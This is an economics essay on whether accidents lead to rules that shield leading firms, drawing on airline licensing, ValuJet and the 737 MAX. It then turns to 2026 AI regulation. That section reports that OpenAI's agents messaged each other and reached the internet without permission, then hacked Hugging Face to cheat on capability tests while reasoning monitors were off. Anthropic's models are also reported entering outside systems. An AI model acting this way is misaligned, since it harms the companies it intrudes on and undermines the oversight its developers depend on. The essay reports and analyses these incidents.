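American aviation law has treated safety and permission to operate as separate questions, whereas a single FDA approval covers both safety and permission to sell a new medicine. From 1938 to 1978, a company needed a federal licence to fly passengers between states, and officials could refuse an airline with safe aircraft and good pilots if they thought a route already had enough flights. The government also certifies that each aircraft design is safe. Licences directly limit the number of competitors, while certification mainly raises the cost of introducing a new aircraft.

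### The 1935 crash and the 1938 Act

On 6 May 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner hit the ground in fog near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. TWA was one of the four largest American airlines, so this accident, unlike the drug disasters, involved a leading firm.

The Bureau of Air Commerce, which oversaw civil flying, blamed a poor weather forecast and misjudgements by the pilot and TWA's ground staff. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed faulty navigation aids, which were the Bureau's responsibility. Time reported that witnesses at the committee's hearings condemned the Bureau almost unanimously for five days. After five more major crashes in the winter of 1936–37, the Commerce Department called about 200 aviation leaders to Washington to look for the causes.

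The U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) created the Civil Aeronautics Authority and made it illegal to run an airline between states without the Authority's certificate. An applicant had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service, and the service had to be "required by the public convenience and necessity". Anyone with an interest in the decision, including a rival airline, could file a protest.

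Airlines already in business had a much easier test. An airline that had flown its routes continuously since 14 May 1938 only had to prove this to get its certificate, unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient.

The Act therefore protected TWA, whose own crash had helped to bring it about. This supports the argument about incentives only to the extent that the crash contributed to the licensing part of the law. The Act put airline licences in one title, safety certificates in another, and a new accident investigation board in a third. A faulty navigation aid is a good reason to improve safety rules and investigations, but not to limit the number of airlines.

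The demand for licences came mainly from the airmail business. Airlines in the early 1930s could not cover their costs with passenger fares and depended on government mail contracts, which the Postmaster General had divided among the major companies. After Senator Hugo Black investigated these awards, President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts in February 1934 and had the Army fly the mail. Twelve people died in eleven weeks, according to Time's *Transport* column. The airlines got the mail back, but on one-year contracts that left them unsure of their income.

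*Time* magazine traced the first serious plan for a single aviation regulator to Black's inquiry. Johnson (2011), in *Taking Off*, a history of interwar aviation policy, also stresses the role of a commission that Roosevelt set up after the airmail dispute. The commission reported in January 1935, four months before Cutting died.

The airlines also wanted the law. In 1936 they left a trade body that manufacturers dominated and, as Time reported, formed the Air Transport Association under Edgar Gorrell. Gorrell later urged Congress to protect its members from what the industry called destructive competition. The industry was delighted when the Act passed.

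Origins, a history site at Ohio State University, gives the crash more credit, saying Copeland's report played a large role in the new law. That is plausible for the safety provisions. The crashes may also have helped the whole bill, since earlier versions had made little headway in Congress. But three years passed between Cutting's death and the Act, and the licensing provisions had strong backing for other reasons. The increase in the chance of rules due to the crash, q, was probably small for the part of the law that protected TWA. In the drug law that Congress passed the same month, by contrast, the elixir deaths led to the section that controlled entry.

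### Forty years without a new trunk airline

From 1940, a successor agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled routes and fares. Adams told the Senate in *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary, United States Department of Transportation* (1977) that no new company had joined the original nineteen trunk airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes. Mergers and failures had cut their number to eleven. Smaller local airlines had entered after the Second World War, but they still carried only about 10 percent of domestic passenger traffic.

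A lack of demand can't explain this. The regulated airlines' traffic grew about 230-fold between 1939 and 1974, according to *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The Board turned down nearly a hundred petitions for new service over roughly the same period.

GAO also estimated how much more passengers paid because of the lack of competition. It based the estimate partly on Pacific Southwest Airways, which the Board did not regulate because the airline flew only within California. GAO adjusted the trunk airlines' costs to reflect efficiencies that Pacific Southwest had achieved, such as more seats on each aircraft, and calculated the fares that would cover those costs plus an ordinary profit. Actual fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22 to 52 percent higher, which cost passengers an extra $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion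 a year.

The airlines did not keep all of that as profit. Adams explained that they could not compete on price, so they added flights and frills. Much of the extra fare therefore paid for empty seats. A rule can cost customers a great deal and still bring the protected firms only a modest regulatory gain, G.

Most of the major regulated airlines still opposed deregulation in 1977, according to the introduction to a debate that year in the magazine *Regulation* (then published by the American Enterprise Institute, now hosted online by the Cato Institute). United Airlines, the largest, supported it. The Board had tended to award new routes to smaller airlines, so United expected to grow faster without regulation. Licensing had entrenched the established airlines as a group, but by the 1970s the leader thought it would do better in open competition.

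Congress ended the system in 1978. Its forty years are strong evidence that a licensing law can keep newcomers out, but weak evidence that an accident produces such a law. Nothing suggests that TWA's managers were thinking of a licensing law when they sent an aircraft into bad weather in 1935.

### ValuJet

After deregulation, an airline no longer had to show that a route needed its service, but it still had to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it was safe. ValuJet, a low-fare airline in Atlanta, did so in 1993 and within three years was flying about 50 old jets. On 11 May 1996, one of them caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo included oxygen generators, which become very hot when they go off, and a maintenance contractor had sent them without their safety caps.

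In February, before the crash, the FAA had begun a special review of ValuJet because of the airline's rapid growth and four recent incidents, FlightGlobal reported. Three days after the crash, the agency's head still told senators that low-cost airlines were as safe as the major ones. On 17 June the FAA grounded ValuJet for what it called "serious deficiencies" in maintenance. Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996) describes how this embarrassed the agency, whose head of regulation announced the next day that he would resign.

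According to Lopez, ValuJet parked 51 aircraft, stood down 4,000 workers and agreed to pay the FAA $2 million to cover the cost of the agency's investigation. The airline had served 31 cities. When it returned, the FAA at first let it fly nine aircraft to four cities, the Los Angeles Times reported in *ValuJet Gets OK to Resume Some Flights*. In 1997 ValuJet merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name.

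Other new airlines also came under closer scrutiny. The FAA planned special inspection programmes for newly certified airlines and for the ten largest, and Congress paid for more inspectors and an improved process for approving newcomers. There was a safety case for this, as GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) found that new airlines appeared to have a worse record than established ones from 1990 to 1994, though it warned that the data needed careful interpretation.

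The most expensive new rule was the FAA's requirement that all airlines install fire detection and suppression systems in cargo holds. By March 2001, airlines had refitted more than 3,400 aircraft at a cost of $300 million, according to AviationPros' *ValuJet Crash Spur Safety Changes*. At about $88,000 per aircraft, each airline's total cost grew with its fleet, so the rule gave large airlines no advantage of scale, although $88,000 is a bigger burden on an old, cheap jet than on a new one. Accident investigators had asked for such systems after a cargo fire in 1988 and the FAA had refused because of the cost, so the deaths of 110 people clearly made the rule more likely.

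Established airlines may well have gained from ValuJet's troubles, especially Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta. FlightGlobal wrote that the crash had raised public concern about aircraft safety more than ever before, including concern about the age of aircraft, which had nothing to do with this fire. Passengers who drew the wrong lesson would have avoided other low-fare airlines too. But none of the airlines that may have benefited had caused the accident, so their gain did not reduce the harm they would suffer from a crash of their own.

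Like the small rival in the worked example, ValuJet had an extra reason to be careful because new rules would hurt it, yet it let its maintenance slip. This is only one airline, but it suggests that managers in a fast-growing company either did not foresee the regulatory consequences of a crash or gave them little weight.

### How an aircraft design gets approved

The 1938 Act required three certificates that still exist. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a factory to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. To get a type certificate, the maker first agrees with the FAA on how to show that the design meets each safety rule. The maker then carries out the tests and calculations, and someone checks the results for the FAA.

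An aircraft maker that changes an existing design can apply to amend the old certificate, in which case many of the unchanged parts do not have to meet the latest rules. Boeing won approval for the 737 MAX this way in March 2017, as the twelfth version of an aircraft that first flew fifty years earlier, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A newcomer has no old certificate to amend, so its whole design must meet current rules.

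The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises large manufacturers to have their own employees approve some of the work on its behalf. This can speed up approval, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. But an employee who finds a fault may have to report it to a boss who wants the aircraft finished. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* covers this criticism and the reply of an expert committee, which warned that radical changes could endanger the system's very good safety record.

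Delegation benefits a company with thousands of engineers most, much as permission to use an in-house laboratory benefited Mattel most. However, Boeing had this advantage before its accidents and stood to lose it afterwards.

### The 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

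The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly criticised the FAA in *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021).

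In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion in compensation to airlines and extra production costs. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Most of that was compensation to airlines, which overlaps with the earlier estimate, and only $244 million was a fine. Boeing avoided a conviction through a second agreement in 2025, worth about $1.1 billion including credit for the first fine.

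In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees could act on its behalf, introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them, and required aircraft manufacturers to tell the FAA about software that can take over the controls. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that power only in 2025.

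These rules could have raised Boeing's profit only if they hurt its competitors more. Its only large competitor is Airbus. European regulators have the main role in approving Airbus's designs, and the FAA reviews their work. The rules on delegation mostly affected American manufacturers, and Boeing was by far the largest of these.

One provision, which affected almost only Boeing, barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The 737 was the only large airliner in production without one, and two new versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval. After Boeing lobbied, Congress waived the deadline for both on condition that the company add other safety features to every MAX. The waiver reduced a cost that the crashes had created but did not give Boeing an advantage over Airbus.

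Stricter certification could still help both companies by discouraging newcomers, such as the Chinese manufacturer COMAC. But the Act can't have raised the barrier much, because a new airliner already cost many billions of dollars and took about a decade to develop. Even if we generously assume that the Act was worth $1 billion to Boeing and that the crashes made it 80 percentage points more likely to pass, the expected gain of $800 million would be about 4 percent of the $18.6 billion.

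Boeing also lost ground to Airbus, as the number of aircraft each company delivered shows.

| | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| January–October 2026 | 524 | 621 | 46% |

The crashes are only part of the reason. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and the FAA limited production while Boeing improved its factories. A strike later that year stopped most production for seven weeks.

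By late 2026 the recovery was incomplete. Catchpole (2026) reported in *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* that Boeing expected to miss its target of about 500 deliveries of the 737 that year. KIRO 7's *Boeing’s 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing to cut its commercial aircraft workforce by about 5 percent. Yet customers placed 165 orders in October 2026 with no cancellations, making it Boeing's best October by that measure since 1997.

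The shortage of alternatives explains much of this loyalty. Airbus had sold most of its production for years ahead, and Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reported that it needed a record 160 deliveries in December to reach its 2026 target of 870. An airline that cancelled a Boeing order would have had to join the back of the Airbus queue. Boeing therefore had some protection from the consequences of its accidents, but because the market had only two suppliers, not because of the new law. A leading AI developer whose customers could move to a rival within a day would have much less protection.

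The MAX is also one of the few cases in which investigators published a company's internal messages and documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on them and stresses competitive pressure. Airbus had announced a more efficient version of its best-selling jet in 2010, and Boeing updated the 737 quickly instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing also wanted to save airlines the cost of extra simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. These are the motives of a firm that is racing a competitor and sees regulation as a cost. On the four premises, the crashes did bring new rules, but the rules hurt Boeing, any offsetting benefit was tiny, and the published record shows no sign that its managers hoped to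 gain from regulation.

### Investigators and shared safety data

The Bureau of Air Commerce investigated the crash that killed Cutting, even though its own equipment was under suspicion. The government had previously kept its accident findings secret, according to Johnson's NASA-archived history. The 1938 Act gave investigations to a separate three-member Air Safety Board. That board lasted only two years, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done the same work since 1967 and has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975.

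The NTSB publishes the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes. It cannot make rules or impose fines, and courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. Its public findings make it harder for the responsible firm to blame the whole industry. A recommendation that names a particular fault tends to produce a narrow rule, such as one requiring fire detectors in cargo holds, and a narrow rule is less likely than a broad licensing law to shut out competitors.

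Regulators don't always act on the findings of a good investigation. Washington Monthly describes air safety reform as usually waiting for "blood on the runway", and cites the DC-10. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight. Everyone survived, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA let the manufacturer handle the repairs voluntarily. In 1974, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people, and the FAA then required the changes. Because the design fault was the same both times, the comparison suggests that the chance of new rules depends heavily on the number of deaths. Similarly, after the first MAX crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

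Airlines also learn from events that never become accidents. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for honest errors they report promptly. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed a joint team to study accident data and agree on precautions. The team aimed to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80 percent in ten years, and reported a cut of 83 percent. A government that copied only the certification of aircraft designs when regulating AI would leave out confidential reporting and the joint study of accidents.

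From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline flying jets had an accident that killed more than one person. For much of that time, four companies carried about 80 percent of domestic passengers. Better aircraft and navigation explain much of this record, and pilots have an unusually strong reason to be careful because they are on board. But the record is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that firms with little competition become careless.

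Similarly, GAO's 1977 report cites research from the years of strict licensing, which found that economic regulation had little effect on airline safety and that fatality rates were unrelated to profits. These findings do not refute the argument about incentives, because licensing already protected the airlines and a crash would not have brought them more protection.

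## AI incidents and rules in 2026

American AI developers face no equivalent of aircraft certification or the NTSB's accident investigations. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers. The public learned what had happened mainly from the two companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its training runs began leaving each other messages in mid-May and reached the internet later that month, both without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how far it went. In early July the agents' activity knocked out part of OpenAI's research system, and testing resumed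 after security staff repaired it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. From 10 July, agents in the tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers that would help them cheat. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own.

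The known harm was small. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agents obtained some passwords and a limited amount of private data, and that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers the public. The agents also used a few accounts at other online services. The same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm.

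OpenAI already used automated monitors to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. This precaution would probably have worked, since OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI left out some other protections on purpose, because the tests were meant to show what the models could do without them.

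Outside experts disagreed about how careless this was. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor, told Stokel-Walker that letting the agents get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the tests were neither well isolated nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said companies had run such tests for years and only the models' abilities had changed. But he also thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the internet.

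In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. According to OpenAI's November post on managing frontier AI risk, the company also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another research model gained limited internet access. No regulator ordered either pause.

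Other companies besides OpenAI had such problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also reported an incident.

### Whether the incident led to new rules

Many of the rules that now apply to AI developers, and some of the main proposals, are older than the incident.

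| Rule or proposal | Origin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | Enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed by legislators before the incident, signed in July 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
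| Anthropic's plan for compulsory testing | Published in June 2026 | Proposal |
| Senate draft bill on AI safety | Reported in September 2026 | Stalled |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |

The incident can't have caused laws that legislators had already passed, so the added chance of rules, q, is zero or very close to it for the first four rows.

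The plan in the fifth row also came too early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set it out in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, when even OpenAI's managers did not understand what their agents were doing. Until then, Anthropic had supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. Amodei now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's own Mythos Preview model was so good at finding security flaws.

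The essay bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. The testers could work for a public agency or for government-authorised private organisations. Developers would also have to report incidents promptly and protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

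The federal government had also begun to act. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) announced an order on advanced AI in June. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a presidential order also asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them.

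Pressure for stricter rules grew sharply in September. Amodei published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing AI development. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Amodei asked each leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, all AI companies in democratic countries to accept common rules, and the United States and China to coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and OpenAI called for standards the same month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A day later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two senators from opposing parties were pressing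 for a vote on their own bill.

The Hugging Face incident was only one possible cause of this pressure. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) stressed the growing number of warnings from inside the industry, where researchers had resigned over safety and prominent leaders were asking for more oversight. Incidents at other companies added to the alarm. These causes are hard to separate because the July incident may have influenced some of the people who resigned or spoke out. But Amodei's June essay shows that at least one leading developer wanted strict federal rules before that incident.

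Congress passed no AI safety law in autumn 2026. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. Each company agreed to control and monitor its most advanced models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the Accord's goals on 3 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will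 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

The incidents clearly influenced the Accord. Under it, companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, which several signatories' models had just done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the Accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

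In the United States, evidence that accidents make new rules more likely is weak so far. It may be too soon to judge, because less than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the elixir deaths and nearly a year after Mattel's first recall over lead paint. The Accord also says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

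The link is clearer in Europe. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3 percent would be about $1.5 billion at its current rate of sales. However, The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption protects this kind of testing. The investigations burden the two companies that had the incidents but not their rivals, so they add to the own loss, L, and bring no regulatory gain.

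### Who would pay for the rules

The three state laws are aimed at large developers. California's covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish their safety procedures, and critical incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. New York's law uses the same revenue threshold but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Its fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that it is the first state to do so.

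A start-up below the threshold avoids most of these costs, unlike the small toymakers that had to pay for laboratory tests after Mattel's recalls. These laws therefore do little to keep newcomers out and, if anything, slightly reduce the leader's advantage over small rivals. The amounts are trivial for OpenAI, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

Other rules could favour the leaders more, depending on how legislators write them. Suppose an auditor keeps ten evaluators inside each developer at $400,000 a year each, roughly what Karpf has seen Anthropic offer new employees. That costs $4 million a year, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of OpenAI's revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. If the rule covered only companies above New York's revenue threshold, the cost could never exceed 0.8 percent of a covered company's revenue.

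A threshold based on computing power would also exempt most start-ups, because few can afford to train a model large enough to reach it. If training costs $200 million and the compulsory tests cost $5 million, the tests add only 2.5 percent to the cost of entering the market. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller developers each year. A slow test could hinder new entrants more than an expensive one, though it would also delay the leader's new models.

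Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would probably help the leading firms most. These models hold prices down because customers can switch to them for little more than the cost of computing. Amodei's plan does not propose a ban, but applying its provisions on protecting weights to every model above the threshold would in effect forbid the most powerful open-weight models, since developers cannot protect weights they have published. Officials might also refuse to permit a release because they could do little to reverse it once people had made copies. However, an American law might not reach developers abroad, and customers could turn to them.

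If such limits followed the July accident, they would also hurt its victim, Hugging Face, because so much of the company's business depends on open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the break-in, in OpenAI's joint announcement, that AI safety instead requires openness and wide access to AI for defenders.

The Accord binds only its six signatories, so for now its costs fall on established companies. But they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If Congress later made those standards compulsory for everyone, the signatories would already comply, while a newcomer might have to rebuild its procedures. The six have a common interest in such a law only where it affects outsiders, because a rule that suits one signatory may hurt another.

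The leading developers have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement to slow AI development could break that law even if its purpose was safety. The summary of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse". An exemption could help developers share safety methods, which they now hesitate to do for fear of antitrust law. It could also let them delay new products together and keep charging high prices for old ones. Companies outside such a pact could catch up and make it less profitable, so its members would have a reason to seek a law that slowed everyone.

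### The argument over regulatory capture

Critics on both left and right suspect that the leading developers want rules that protect them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The libertarian magazine *Reason* cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress that Facebook had the resources to comply with new rules and that a smaller company might find it harder. His testimony is evidence that the head of a leading technology company foresaw this advantage, but it doesn't show that Facebook took less care because of it.

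Karpf makes the most detailed case against Amodei's September essay. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says the proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which he regards as the current winner of the AI race. Amodei proposes that governments require the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is Salop and Scheffman's case of a standard that the dominant firm already meets.

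Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside the company would stay independent. If they earn much less than Anthropic's own staff, they will end up applying to work there, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and prefers government inspectors who can issue fines. Weak auditors would be bad for safety, but rivals could satisfy them cheaply, so the rule would be unlikely to create a high barrier to entry.

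Amodei's defenders can reply that the risks are real, as the break-in showed, and that the rules would constrain Anthropic first, because the company with the most capable model is the most likely to have a release blocked. Anthropic supported all three state laws, which cover Anthropic but not start-ups, and it promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In his June essay, Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and admits that rigid rules can be wasteful. In Anthropic's experience, 95 percent of the effort of complying with a fixed list of safety requirements can go to things that hardly matter.

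Both sides can be right. In Yandle's story the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, but one company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. Its motive doesn't affect how much it profits. Karpf does not estimate the profit, which may be modest because Anthropic's most important rivals, OpenAI and Google, can easily pay for testing. OpenAI has also been adding monitoring and isolation since July for its own reasons, so a law requiring them would now cost it less.

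A chief executive's sincerity matters more for how the company behaves before an accident. One who fears a catastrophe has a reason other than profit to prevent it. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, Basu reported. Karpf answers that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the shares.

If a testing law passed and favoured Anthropic, part of Anthropic's gain would come from OpenAI's accident, in which Anthropic bore none of the losses. The largest American drug companies seem to have benefited from thalidomide in the same way. The prospect of such a gain would weaken Anthropic's reasons to help OpenAI prevent accidents. It would weaken Anthropic's reasons to prevent its own accidents only if those also made the law more likely, as its four reported cases might have done.

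### What the companies lost

OpenAI's clearest loss was time. It moved staff from other work to security and safety, stopped major training runs, and began monitoring far more of its research. In August it said these changes had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

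Some of this spending will prevent later accidents, so it is only partly a penalty for the old failure. OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout, and on 29 September it announced many new ones. By comparison, regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months. The European investigations could still lead to restrictions on what OpenAI sells, but they had not done so by early December.

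Investors' reactions are hard to measure because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, which makes an event study like those of the drug recalls impossible. In late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That rules out a collapse in confidence, but not a drop of several percent in the company's value, which would amount to tens of billions of dollars.

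Sales figures don't clearly show how customers reacted to the incident either. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune in December. The incident may have put some customers off, but the slowdown came more than two months after the disclosure, while Anthropic was competing hard for the same business. Anthropic is a poor comparison because its growth also slowed and it had its own incidents.

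As a rough calculation, suppose the delays cost OpenAI $500 million, or 1 percent of a year's revenue, and the incident raised the chance of a federal testing law by 10 percentage points. To offset even half of the loss, the law would have to be worth $2.5 billion to OpenAI. That is a lot to expect from a law that could also block OpenAI's own releases. If Anthropic gained most from the law, OpenAI's G might be negative.

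The pauses made the incident much more expensive for OpenAI than the disclosed harm to Hugging Face alone would suggest. If OpenAI had carried on as before and lost only $50 million, a law worth $250 million would have offset half of the loss.

### Why OpenAI did not take more care

No public evidence shows that OpenAI, or any other developer, took less care in 2026 because it expected to gain from new rules. OpenAI blames gaps in monitoring, poor communication between teams, and training that had rewarded its models for cheating. The company has an interest in how people see these failures, but the outside experts' criticisms are broadly similar. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other systems. If they did, haste or overconfidence would be enough to explain it.

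OpenAI's lobbying also suggests that it saw regulation as a burden. According to Booth, California and New York require a report only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure, and that OpenAI and others successfully lobbied to weaken it. A company that hoped accidents would lead to helpful rules would want the public to hear about them, at least when they happened to rivals.

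The timing also makes it less likely that the prospect of favourable regulation influenced how closely OpenAI watched its tests. OpenAI was making that decision in the spring and early summer of 2026, six months after Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House called a costly tangle of state laws. A manager who skipped the monitoring in May had little reason to expect that a break-in would lead to a federal licensing law, let alone one that favoured OpenAI. Managers making the same decision in 2027 will know that the incidents of 2026 led to an agreement under which the largest companies help write the standards.

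## Whether a protected leader takes more care or less

None of the industries examined so far shows a leader cutting its safety spending because it expected protection. Economic theory also gives reason to doubt that one would, since a firm with fewer rivals may have a stronger incentive to be safe, and a leader that wants strict rules might get them by being safer than everyone else.

### Why fewer rivals can mean more care

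Daughety and Reinganum, in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, model several firms that first choose how much to spend on product safety, for example through research or better design. The firms then see each other's choices and decide how much to produce. Customers know how safe each product is and pay less for a riskier one. Each firm therefore bears the full cost of harm to its customers, partly as damages and partly as a lower price.

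Spending on safety research is a fixed cost that lowers the expected harm from every unit a firm sells, so a firm with larger sales benefits more from the same research. When more firms enter the market, each sells less and therefore spends less on safety.

Competition also gives firms one reason to make their products safer. When a firm does so, its rivals cut their output, which lets the safer firm sell more or charge more. Daughety and Reinganum call this "business stealing", and a monopolist can't benefit from it. The table applies their reasoning to the earlier Cournot example, in which three identical firms sell 3 units each. Suppose a precaution lowers the combined cost of production and expected harm by one cent per unit.

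| Firms in the market | Units each firm sells | Saving on those units | Gain from rivals' lower output | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 cents | 1.5 cents | 4.5 cents |
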